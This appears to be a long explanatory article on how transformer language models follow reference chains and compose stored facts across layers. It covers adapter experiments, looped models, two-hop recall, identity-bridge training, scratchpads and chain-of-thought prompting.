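| 20 | 9 | 4 lines up |
| 21 | 13 | 6 lines up |
| 22 | 16 | 7 lines up |

The distance grows more gradually than in pointer doubling, and the attention covers several earlier lines at once. To attend further up, a line needs the names of the variables defined there. Probes in Ouro found names from three to six lines up, even at lines that the relay had not yet resolved. Blocking each line's attention to its *parent line*, the line that defines the variable it refers to, made names from four lines up harder to read. This suggests that attention to parent lines passes names down the chain and that later layers use those names to attend further up.

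The links to parent lines are essential. When the team cut them in layers 14 to 22 of Qwen3-8B, accuracy on chains of six, eight and twelve lines fell to 53%, 48% and 55%, about the 50% expected from guessing between two chains. When the team cut them in layers 23 to 29 instead, after the relay had finished, accuracy was 100%, 100% and 98%.

The add-on relies on attention heads in the frozen model. On interleaved sixteen-line programs, disabling the ten heads that read parent lines most strongly lowered accuracy from 89% to 53%, while disabling ten random heads in the same layers lowered it to 83%. The add-on also had to act on the program itself, because applying it only at the question extended the chain the model could follow by just two to four lines.

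### The add-on has to come early enough

Moving the add-on up one layer can remove most of its benefit. In Qwen3-8B, an add-on at layer 20 gave a reach of 20.5 lines, while one trained the same way at layer 21 gave 5.2. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B have similar limits between layers 12 and 15. A relay that starts before the limit can continue past it, but an add-on placed after the limit can't start one.

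Other kinds of edit behave the same way. A more common form of LoRA, which adapts the weight matrices inside a layer, brought accuracy on 24-line inputs to 90% when applied at layer 14 but only 52.5% at layer 26.

Jin and colleagues tried to predict the limit from the frozen model alone, using the layer at which references lose half their effect at their own tokens. They registered the prediction before testing four new models, and it fell within their preset tolerance for three of them. Across all nine models, the average error was 2.22 layers. A simpler rule that they chose afterward, placing the limit 48% of the way up the model, had an average error of 2.27 layers. Either method gives an engineer a rough place to start looking.

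If the model follows the chain in its middle layers, running those layers again should let it follow the chain further. Researchers tested this by passing Qwen3-8B's residual stream through layers 14 to 22 a second and third time, with an add-on trained for this. On 64-line chains, accuracy rose from 34% after one pass to 66% after two and 92% after three.

Add-ons also helped the looped models. With an add-on at layer 6 trained on chains of up to 40 lines, Ouro-1.4B followed chains of 60 lines after four loops, about 146 after six, and at least 160 after eight. A second training run reached 52 lines after four loops. When the add-on acted only in the first loop, the unmodified later loops still followed chains of about 25 lines. Extra loops eventually stop helping, and both Ouro and Huginn follow shorter chains when they run far more loops than in training.

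The gain depends on the middle layers that come after the add-on. An add-on used only in Ouro's last loop reached 21.6 lines at layer 6 but 2.6 at layer 20, about the same as the frozen model.

### Does the frozen model already have the ability?

Jin and colleagues conclude that a model's weights may be able to follow the chain even when its direct answer is wrong. But they trained the add-on on this task, so it may have learned a skill the model lacked.

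Several results suggest that the add-on doesn't supply the whole method. It can't pass information between lines, and the gain depends on particular heads that already existed. The same recipe also gives very different results in different models. It brought Llama-3.2-1B to only 6 lines and Qwen3-0.6B to 13, while most of the larger models reached 24 or more. The recipe was also applied to copies of an OLMo model saved early in its training, and it gave a reach of 10.2 lines after 84 billion tokens and 23.7 after 336 billion. Without the add-on, both copies reached fewer than two lines. The model was therefore learning something useful for long chains that didn't show in its ordinary answers.

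These findings complicate Allen-Zhu's advice to include reasoning examples in the training text well before the first trillion tokens. Allen-Zhu argues that later training tends to sharpen skills a model already has, but near-chance scores on the birth-year question don't show that the models lacked the skill. Many of them might have followed the chain after an edit like Jin and colleagues', which Allen-Zhu did not try. The two results are compatible if ordinary text teaches the parts of the method but seldom rewards using them for more than a few steps.

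"Has the ability" is true only in a narrow sense, though. The experiments show that a small trained change makes long chains possible, but a user who can only write prompts can't make that change. Jin and colleagues also note that they trained a separate add-on for each kind of task and traced the mechanism in detail only in Qwen3-8B and Ouro-1.4B. Interleaving the lines or adding a third chain lowered accuracy a lot. Predictions on Wikipedia text barely changed, but this is a narrow check for side effects. The skill carries over to some other formats. An add-on trained on three-chain programs of up to five lines raised accuracy on five-line JavaScript programs from 41% to 99%, and on sentences such as "B means the same as A" from 0% to 94%.

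The team then tested the models on *MuSiQue*, a benchmark closer to ordinary reading, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. With the relevant paragraphs in the prompt, and without writing out intermediate steps, Qwen3-8B answered 52.9% of 900 questions correctly. An add-on at layer 6, trained on MuSiQue, raised this by 11.4 points and beat an add-on at layer 30 by 13 points. In OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the best early add-ons gained 9.4 and 17.9 points. The team chose the best layers using the same questions it used to measure the gains, which inflates the gains somewhat. With the add-on at layer 14, which the team had fixed in advance, Qwen3-8B gained 9.3 points on average. Ouro-1.4B improved most on four-hop questions, from 40% to 58%. These results support adapting early layers, but the researchers did not check whether a relay produces the gains.

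### Do models spend more layers on longer chains?

If a model works through a chain step by step, longer chains should use more of its layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found no sign of this. The experiments, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, skipped one layer at a time and measured how much later computation changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later predictions, so later positions don't seem to reuse results from those layers. The average depth of the influential layers also didn't increase with the number of hops in a question. In arithmetic problems, every input token stayed important until about the middle of the network, and later terms in the calculation didn't need later layers.

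They also compared a shallow model with a deeper one and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers. Jin and colleagues' reading stretch only partly fits this account, because it starts at a similar relative depth in every model but doesn't get wider in deeper ones.

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found some adaptation in a more controlled test. It used CLUTRR, which generates short family stories, here requiring 2 to 10 hops. A story might say that Michael has a son called John and that John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to complete the statement that Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". To see at which layer the answer emerged, the team used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final output step to the residual stream at an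 earlier layer.

In the larger models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answers to questions about short stories began to appear several layers earlier than answers about long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference and answered poorly at every length. In patching experiments, information about a relation generally spread to other tokens at earlier layers when the story was longer. The team calls this evidence limited, and it suggests that story length modestly changes the layers at which the computation happens.

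CLUTRR is also a weaker test of following references than a program with several chains. The stories contain no irrelevant people, and in the examples the sentences follow the order of the chain, so a model could combine the relations in order without matching any names. Sibling relations often leave the answer unchanged, so a ten-hop story may require fewer than ten steps. On copy chains, the number of layers needed seems to depend less on the length of the chain. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it took 23 layers for the right word to become the top candidate in at least half the programs, whether the chain had one line or four.

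Results from Phi-4-Reasoning support Jin and colleagues' distinction between what a model computes and what it answers. The logit lens gave the right relation for up to 50% of the ten-hop stories at intermediate layers but 10% at the last layer, where the model often predicted a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format did not suit the model.

Training on the stories made the models' use of depth clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models either by applying LoRA to the attention parts or by retraining every weight. Both versions learned the task and used more layers for longer stories. The fully retrained models used far more of their layers for the task, but they lost their general language ability and got worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, which were longer than any in training. The LoRA models had neither problem. The researchers suggest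 that a model that already uses all its layers for the training lengths has none left for longer chains. However, their generator fits every story into three generations, so the longest stories contain more sibling relations and may be easier to solve with shortcuts.

### What the strongest models can do

The open models in these experiments can typically follow two to four lines, and the strongest closed models do much better. When the prompt lists the full table for every hop and repeats the whole problem, Claude Opus 4.5 follows two or three lookups without error and gets four right more than 75% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answers lookup questions of up to ten hops perfectly without writing out any steps.

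Questions about stored facts are harder, but the best models have improved on them too. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions directly when a few hundred meaningless tokens followed each question. GPT-4 answered about 10% and 4%. In September 2026, Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts and told both models to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning for any of the 540 answers from each model.

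One group of questions shows the effect of adding hops. The simplest version names Belgrade, and the model has to identify the inventor its airport honors, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and give the element with that atomic number. The other versions replace the city's name with increasingly indirect descriptions.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
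|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| By the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| By the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol's at two to three. Subramani acknowledges that the study is informal. Each percentage comes from putting one question to the model 20 or 50 times, so it measures how reliably the model answers that question and is weak evidence about other questions of the same length. Astra may also get some answers without working through every hop, though Subramani thinks this is unlikely for most of them.

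The cause of the improvement is uncertain. Subramani thinks Astra is a looped transformer and suspects that looping explains much of the gain, because the model could recall stored facts again on each loop and carry forward far more information than one written word holds. Subramani says OpenAI attributes the gain to greater general intelligence rather than to loops. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, treated Astra's architecture as rumor that same month. The experiments on Ouro and Huginn suggest that loops alone would not be enough, since both models gained little from extra loops until an add-on started the relay.

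## When the missing value is a stored fact

To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" directly, a model has to recall the bridge entity, John Lennon, from its weights and then use it to recall his spouse. Models are much worse at this than at following chains in a prompt. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt gave the facts under invented names, among 16 decoy chains, the models followed chains of up to three hops at least 94% of the time. When they had to recall the facts, they correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops, although every fact involved was stored in their weights.

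Researchers have proposed two explanations, one based on timing and one on form. A transformer seems to store many of its facts in the feed-forward parts of particular layers. According to the timing explanation, the second recall can't happen if the layers that store Lennon's marriage come before the layer where "John Lennon" first appears in the residual stream, because each layer runs only once.

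According to the form explanation, a network can learn two facts and still fail to combine them, because the vector it produces when recalling the first may not work as the starting point for recalling the second. To complete "The performer of 'Imagine' is", the network only needs a vector that gives Lennon's name a high score at the output. To complete "The spouse of John Lennon is", it starts from the vectors it computes when it reads his name. Neither task requires these vectors to be alike.

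### Recalling the bridge too late

Biran and colleagues proposed the timing explanation in 2024, after testing six LLaMA and Pythia models with 32 to 80 layers. They built their questions from Wikidata, an online database of facts, and removed those that a model could answer from a fragment such as "The spouse of the performer is". They then compared the questions a model got right with those it got wrong despite answering each hop correctly when asked separately.

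They used *Patchscopes* to find where each entity appears. This method copies a vector into another prompt that leads the model to describe an entity, then checks which entity the model describes. The bridge entity appeared mostly in early layers, at the last token of the entity the question starts from (here, "Imagine"). The answer appeared later, at the last token of the prompt. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it didn't. The timing explanation predicts this delay, but in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the models answered incorrectly.

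The team then tried *back-patching*, which takes a vector from a later layer, puts it back at the same position in an earlier layer and reruns the layers in between. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that the models had failed. That is a generous count, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. Still, the models often had the knowledge they needed but too few layers left to use it. Back-patching works only if early layers can use a late vector, so for these questions the vector's form can't have completely prevented them from using it.

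*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that in Llama 3, the answer was often readable at an earlier layer than the bridge entity, and that this happened more often with more hops. If the model finished one recall before starting the next, the bridge entity should be readable first. But the model may use an entity before a decoding method can detect it, and it may reach some answers by a direct association that skips the bridge.

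### Storing each fact twice

A network can avoid the timing problem by keeping a second copy of its facts in later layers. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found signs of this in 8-layer transformers trained from scratch. Their data had 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. They trained on all 40,000 facts but built the two-hop training questions from only 95% of them. After about 14,000 steps, the network correctly answered over 99% of its training questions but at most 9.2% of new ones. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all the new ones too. This delayed improvement is called *grokking*.

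In the finished network, the lower layers find the bridge entity by layer 5, and the upper layers use it to recall the answer. Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much each method has to store. Training included 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop questions, so a network that memorizes everything must store 313,600 answers in its weights. A network that combines facts stores the 40,000 facts in its lower layers and at most 38,000 of them again in its upper layers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gradually favors the method that stores less.

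However, training does not push the upper layers to store a fact that never appears as a second hop. On two-hop questions built from the remaining 5% of facts, the network found the right bridge entity but still had not learned to answer correctly after 2 million steps.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, traced this failure to the second hop. In a similar network, facts that training had never used in two-hop questions eventually worked as first hops but never as second hops. When the team kept some facts out of the second hop in training, while still showing them alone and as first hops, the network failed exactly the questions that needed one of those facts as the second hop. Finding the bridge entity was not the difficulty, since it was readable 92% of the time while the network was still memorizing and could barely answer any new two-hop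 question.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for the second copy by measuring how much a network stores. Earlier work had found that a fully trained transformer memorizes about 2 bits of facts per parameter. Suppose there are 1,000 people, each with 17 relations such as "mother" or "boss" that lead to someone chosen at random. Choosing one person out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The number of parameters a network needs then depends on how it answers two-hop questions. (The table leaves out people's names and other properties, which the researchers also counted.)

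| How the network answers | Bits to store | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| One set of facts, used twice | 169,000 | 85,000 |
| A separate set of facts for each hop | 339,000 | 169,000 |
| Every two-hop answer memorized | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

The researchers trained networks with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on 1,000 to 250,000 invented people. When the networks answered directly, the amount of information they stored was far more consistent with keeping a separate set of facts for each hop than with either alternative. With a chain of thought, the amount was consistent with a single set, because the network writes the bridge entity as a token and can look it up again from the first layer. Tests on new questions also supported separate storage in networks that answered directly. These networks could combine two facts in a new way only if training had already used one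 as a first hop and the other as a second hop.

The measurements are rough. On single facts, the networks stored about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 2, and 12-layer networks followed the pattern less closely than 4-layer ones. Probes found no clear difference between networks that combined facts and networks that had memorized the answers. The evidence for a second copy therefore comes from capacity and from which new questions the networks could answer, and nobody has located the copy in these networks. This evidence also doesn't show why the copy is necessary. Later layers might need their own copy of the facts because the earlier layers have already run, or because the bridge entity reaches them in a different form.

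When each person had only four relations, small networks never learned to combine facts. They filled their capacity with memorized two-hop answers. Combining facts would have given better scores, but to learn the single facts, the networks would first have had to get worse at the questions they had memorized.

### Two facts learned separately

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether large pretrained models can combine facts they have just learned. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 pairs of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, training also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with a chain of thought. For the other 243 pairs, the models saw only the individual facts, each in 30 wordings, and had to combine them at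 test time.

The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and did well on the new two-hop questions with a chain of thought, but when they answered directly they did no better than chance. The two open models assigned the correct answers no more probability than answers shuffled at random between questions, so they had not learned even part of the skill.

Timing can't be the whole explanation. If training put facts in random layers, Russ's marriage would come before Hay's birthplace about half the time, and the models should have answered about half the questions. To make sure the first hop came first, the researchers trained Llama's first-hop facts only in layers 0 to 12 and its second-hop facts only in layers 12 to 24. Llama still failed when it had to answer directly. They also rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge entity at layer 10, but it learned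 to do this only for the training questions, not for new ones.

Direct answers did work when both facts appeared in the same training document, although the model may not be recalling two separate facts in that case. A text that mentions Russ, then Hay, then Showing can teach the model to associate Russ with Showing directly. Direct answers also worked when the prompt contained both facts among ten unrelated pairs, because the model could then look up both facts with attention, as in a copy chain.

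The more surprising success came from combining invented facts with real ones. The team taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favorite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favorite language. During pretraining, the model had learned who created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of two-hop questions directly. It recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it failed most of the questions for which it knew both facts.

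Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact makes a difference. Results from the small networks suggest an explanation, since new facts there can serve as first hops but not as second hops. A pretrained model has probably seen many texts in which an indirect reference to Scala is followed by a statement about it, which could train the later layers to recall facts about Scala. It has seen no such texts about Hay.

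Results on real-world questions are hard to interpret because the answer may have appeared in the model's training text. Invented facts rule this out, but they differ from ordinary training data in that each bridge entity appears in only two facts and at most one two-hop question.

### Producing an entity and reading it

Balesni and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning gives the model a vector that makes it write "Hay" but that it can't use to look up Hay's birthplace. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how this could happen in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, using an 8-layer transformer and data like those of Wang and colleagues.

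When the network processes a single fact, such as Hay's birthplace, the lower layers recall a vector for "Showing" by the middle of the network, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question about Russ, the lower layers produce "Hay" instead, and the upper layers must combine it with "birthplace" to recall "Showing". Training on the single fact never trains the upper layers to do this.

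To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues used a linear map to predict the network's final vector from its vector at layer 5. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts, as we would expect if the upper layers did little more than pass the answer on, but much worse for two-hop questions. The team then trained only the upper layers further, on facts that had never appeared in two-hop questions, giving them the internal vectors for the entity and the relation instead of words. The network saw no new two-hop questions during this training, but it became much better at those that used these facts as second hops.

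The extra training both stored the facts in the upper layers and taught those layers to start from an internal vector, so it can't show whether the original problem was a missing copy of the facts or a mismatch in the form of the input. Looped transformers come closer to separating the two explanations, because the same layers and the same facts serve both hops. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that looping helps but leaves accuracy far from perfect, which it attributes to form. When Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, passed the bridge entity on as a token embedding, two of three looped designs trained only on answers succeeded almost perfectly.

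### Teaching a network that b is b

If the problem is form, the simplest remedy is to teach the network that the entity it produces and the entity it reads are the same. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, did this by adding training examples in which the input is a bridge entity *b* and the correct output is also *b*. The rest of the training data contained only single facts, from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*, and the test was to get from *a* to *c*.

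Without the extra examples, the networks failed. With them, several kinds of transformer correctly answered nearly every two-hop question in the simplest version of the task, which has one relation per hop. When the researchers kept only some of the "b is b" examples, accuracy was close to the fraction they kept.

But a network can pass this test without taking two steps. The researchers got similar results from a much simpler model, which gives each input token a row of scores, adds the rows together and outputs whatever has the highest total. It has no later layer in which a second recall could follow the first. An invented example with two chains, *a*₁ to *b*₁ to *c*₁ and *a*₂ to *b*₂ to *c*₂, shows how it works:

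| Input | Score for b₁ | Score for b₂ | Score for c₁ | Score for c₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| b₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | b₁ |
| r₁ (first relation) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| r₂ (second relation) | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | |
| a₁ + r₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | b₁ |
| b₁ + r₂ | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | c₁ |
| a₁ + r₁ + r₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | c₁ |

The extra example makes the row for *b*₁ favor *b*₁, and the fact about *c*₁ makes it favor *c*₁ too. The training examples only require the row for *a*₁ to favor *b*₁, but gradient training tends toward solutions with few independent patterns, so this row takes on the whole pattern of the row for *b*₁, including a 1 for *c*₁. If that entry were 0, *c*₁ and *c*₂ would tie on the two-hop question. Lin and colleagues prove that in the simplest version of the task, with enough entities, this model gets every two-hop question right if training includes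 the "b is b" examples and every one wrong if it doesn't.

The identity bridge therefore restores correct answers by linking *a* to *c* directly, and gives only weak support to the form explanation. With this shortcut, accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations rose from one to nine, in both the simple model and standard transformers. Venuto and Venuto (*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, 2026) found that "b is b" examples produced no generalization in a harder task with 20 relations. Lin and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy with smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay. In those networks, the vector for "the first relation of *a*" moved close to the vector for *b*, as the form explanation would require.

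The shortcut may operate in large models too. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts and then gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of". Fine-tuning had raised the probability of the birthplace of the novel's author, most clearly for the two-hop questions the models now answered correctly.

Venuto and Venuto found another change to the data that worked on their harder task. They presented every fact a second time, with a placeholder token that moved the fact's relation to the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. Their network then learned to answer two-hop questions built from facts it had never seen combined. It failed when only those facts were repeated in the new format, or when training contained no two-hop questions. The network apparently learned the method from its two-hop examples and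 extended it to the uncombined facts once all the facts shared a format. Venuto and Venuto tested only two hops, on invented data.

### Writing a fact so that the model can use it

The clearest evidence for the form explanation in pretrained models comes from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026). Shi fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on changed facts, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models output the new fact at least 97% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. Before fine-tuning, they answered 51% to 54% of the original versions of these questions correctly.

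Shi then replaced a single vector, at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", with the vector that the original model computes at "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on the fine-tuning method. Inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The model could evidently still recall facts about Japan, but fine-tuning had failed to supply a vector from which to start recalling them.

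The bridge entity must also be in the right form before the second recall begins. In the original models, inserting the right entity into a question helped in early and middle layers but failed in late ones.

Shi turned this into a training method by adding a penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

where *h* is the model's vector at the end of the phrase, in a chosen layer, and *e* is the vector that the original model computes in that layer when it reads "Japan". Another penalty keeps the vectors for other people's countries where they were. Accuracy on the two-hop questions rose to 71%, 62% and 63% in the three models, higher than the models had scored with their original facts.

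Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of *e*. It was 22% to 23% when Shi replaced *e* with the direction that makes the model output the word "Japan", and 25% to 27% with the model's input embedding of the word. Balesni and colleagues had aimed their extra training signals at these same two targets, which may be why the signals failed. On Balesni and colleagues' test with invented people and real second facts, Shi's method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%. The model scored 67% when the question named the real entity.

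Shi's experiments leave out the hardest case, in which both facts are new. The bridge entity is then unfamiliar too, so there is no vector for it in the original model to imitate, and the later layers may have no copy of the second fact.

### From Dallas to Austin

When both facts are familiar, both recalls can succeed. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, combining its representation of Texas with another that amounts to "say a capital". Lindsey and colleagues could change the answer by replacing the representation of Texas, so the bridge entity must be available early enough and in a form that the second recall can use. Merin's experiment on countries and capitals in Qwen2.5-7B supports the same conclusion.

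These cases are favorable because pretraining text mentions Texas constantly, often as the subject of further facts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin. Both experiments show that a pretrained transformer can recall a fact and use it as the subject of another recall in a single forward pass, but not how often it does so with less familiar facts.

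## What changes when the model writes the value down

A model that writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it names the capital doesn't have to recall both facts in one pass through its layers. A transformer generates one token at a time, and for each new token it runs again on all the text so far. Once the model has written "Texas", the word enters at the first layer like any word in the prompt, so every layer can use it to recall the capital. It also enters in the same form as in the training text from which the model learned facts about Texas. This removes both obstacles from the previous section, recalling the bridge entity too late and recalling it in the wrong form.

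### The three-line program, written out

The program a = 5, b = a + 3, c = b works the same way. Before it answers a question about c, the model might write:

```
b = 8
c = 8
```

The line b = 8 has the same form as a = 5. A network that can look up a has what it needs to look up b, because 8 is now a token next to the variable's name, where every later position can find it.

Writing each number takes three layers. For the 8 in c = 8, the work happens at the equals sign after c:

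1. Layer 1 copies the name c to the equals sign. It also copies the name on the left of every line to that line's last token.
2. Layer 2 searches the program for the line that defines c, and fetches the reference b.
3. Layer 3 searches for a line that gives b as a plain number, finds b = 8, and copies the 8.

For the 8 in b = 8, layer 2 fetches "a" and "plus 3". Layer 3 then finds a = 5, and its feed-forward part does the addition. A fourth line such as d = c × 2 would also take three layers, because the model would already have written c as a number. A longer chain therefore takes more tokens but no more layers. The table compares this with the two kinds of direct answer, for programs in which each line refers to the one before.

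| | Layers, 3 lines | Layers, 40 lines | Tokens, 3 lines | Tokens, 40 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, one line per layer | 4 | 41 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct, pointer doubling | 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Written lines | 3 | 3 | 7 | 155 |

Longer lines can save a layer. In a copy chain, the model could write c = b = 8, which splits the two searches between two tokens. Each search then takes two layers, but each written line takes six tokens instead of four, counting the line break.

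This count leaves out the choice of which name to write next. If the program defines every name before using it, the model can go through the lines in order, though it will write some values that the answer doesn't need. Otherwise it has to work out an order first. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, found that models can compute values correctly but fail to order the names. They trained small transformers on fragments such as A = 100, B = 101, in which B is always one more than A, with unrelated letters mixed in. They then tested the models on whole chains that had never appeared in training. Given the correct earlier steps, the models wrote the next value correctly, but on their own they almost never put the letters in the right order. One worked example that showed the order raised their scores sharply. The skill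 appeared only in models with at least two layers and two attention heads.

A written value is also exact. Inside the network, a lookup copies a mixture that is mostly the right vector, and the next lookup starts from that mixture, so small errors can build up. When the model writes the value down, it has to choose one token, which removes the small errors. But if it chooses the wrong token, that token becomes an input to every later step.

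### Scratchpads and chains of thought

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) named this method the scratchpad in *Show Your Work*. They trained a language model with 137 billion parameters to predict a Python program's output by writing a trace, which repeats each line of code as it runs and then lists every variable with its current value. For a function that doubles 6 twice, the trace shows the variable as 6, then 12, then 24. The model writes the full list after every line, so each step needs only the latest list.

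On small synthetic programs, the model trained to write traces was right 41.5% of the time, compared with 20% for direct answers. On programs written by people, with only 374 problems to train on, direct answers did better, solving 10.3% of the test problems against 5.1% for traces. Adding about 17,000 programs that the model itself had generated to the training data raised traces to 17.3% and lowered direct answers to 5.1%.

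Traces also give the model more information during training, which could explain the gain by itself. To check, the team further trained models that had learned long addition with a scratchpad, this time to answer directly. These models did no better than models that had never seen a scratchpad, so the steps helped only when the model wrote them while answering.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got similar gains without training by putting a few worked solutions into the prompt. Eight worked solutions raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9% on school-level math problems. They then tested other explanations for the gain on the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA. In one test, the examples showed a row of dots before the answer, so the model had more tokens to compute with but wrote down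 no intermediate results. In another, the examples showed the steps after the answer.

| What the examples show | Math problems | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 5.8% | 49.0% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 7.2% | 50.7% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 0.0% | 50.2% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 77.5% | 99.6% |

In the last-letters task, the model joins the final letters of the words in a name. In the coin task, it says whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it, so guessing scores 50%. The causal mask explains the third row, since an answer can't draw on text that comes after it. If the worked solutions had helped only by activating relevant knowledge, their position should have mattered less.

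The dots test is weaker evidence because nobody had trained LaMDA to use dots. Even with a model trained to use them, He and colleagues expect dots to help only with work the network can do in parallel.

Writing out steps didn't help small models. PaLM with 8 billion parameters scored 4.9% on the math problems without steps and 4.1% with them. Wei and colleagues found that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and a written value helps only if it is correct. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) supports the idea that the intermediate values are the part of the written steps that matters. Removing the tokens that held no intermediate results did not lower performance, while replacing intermediate values with random ones changed the output.

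### One layer is enough

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* studies an extreme case of using tokens in place of layers. The input lists the links of two separate chains in any order, followed by a starting point, and the model has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. With the links 4→7, 2→9, 7→1 and 9→3 and the starting point 4, the answer is 1. Guessing between the two ends scores 50%.

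The paper first proves that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always answer this correctly without writing intermediate steps. For any number of layers, there is a chain length and a mix of starting points on which accuracy stays below 100% by some fixed amount. The proof assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as the circuit argument for stored facts did. It also covers models that write a fixed number of steps, so the number of steps has to grow with the chain length. But the theorem doesn't specify how long the chain has to be, and it doesn't show that accuracy falls to chance.

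One layer is enough to follow the chain if the model can write as many steps as it needs. Each link is a single token that encodes both of its ends, so no earlier layer has to carry names between tokens. If the latest point is 4, its query vector matches the link that starts there, 4→7. The attention head copies the other end, and the model writes 7. The model repeats this until it reaches the end of the chain. Larger weights make each step as reliable as we like, whatever the chain's length.

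Training that rewards only the final answer may not find this solution. The model could also earn nearly the full reward by wandering along the right chain, mostly backward and sometimes forward, until it reaches the end. The paper proves that training leads to the direct walk if enough examples start close to the end of their chain, and that the training time then grows with the square of the chain length. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behavior barely changes, even over a training time that grows exponentially with the chain length.

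This happens because an untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated point. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward is random. If the chance of a jump is 10% at each step, a two-step walk avoids jumping 81% of the time, but a fifty-step walk only 0.5% of the time. Rewards on long chains then carry almost no information about which steps were good, much as the score on sparse parity doesn't reflect partial progress.

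The theorems cover a simplified model with no softmax and a slight initial preference for stepping forward, in which only the attention matrix changes. In a more realistic setting, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on systems of equations and tested it on problems of the highest difficulty, 15. It scored 52.9% after training on these alone and 96.2% after training on an even mix of difficulties 1 to 15. A language model classified 100 of the correct solutions to a version with a single chain. In 98 of them, the trained model had written out the references backward from the question and then computed the values forward. This procedure also settles the order in which to write the names.

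### What training on written steps builds

In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked inside an 8-layer transformer trained to write its steps. (This is not the Yao team that measured the effect of each extra hop.) They used the same kind of invented facts as Wang and colleagues. For every two-hop question in training, the network had to output the bridge entity and then the answer.

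A network trained to write the intermediate value down learned to answer nearly all new questions within about 4,000 steps, far sooner than a network trained only on answers. It also learned to answer most of the questions built from the 5% of facts that appeared in training only on their own, which Wang and colleagues' network had failed to do.

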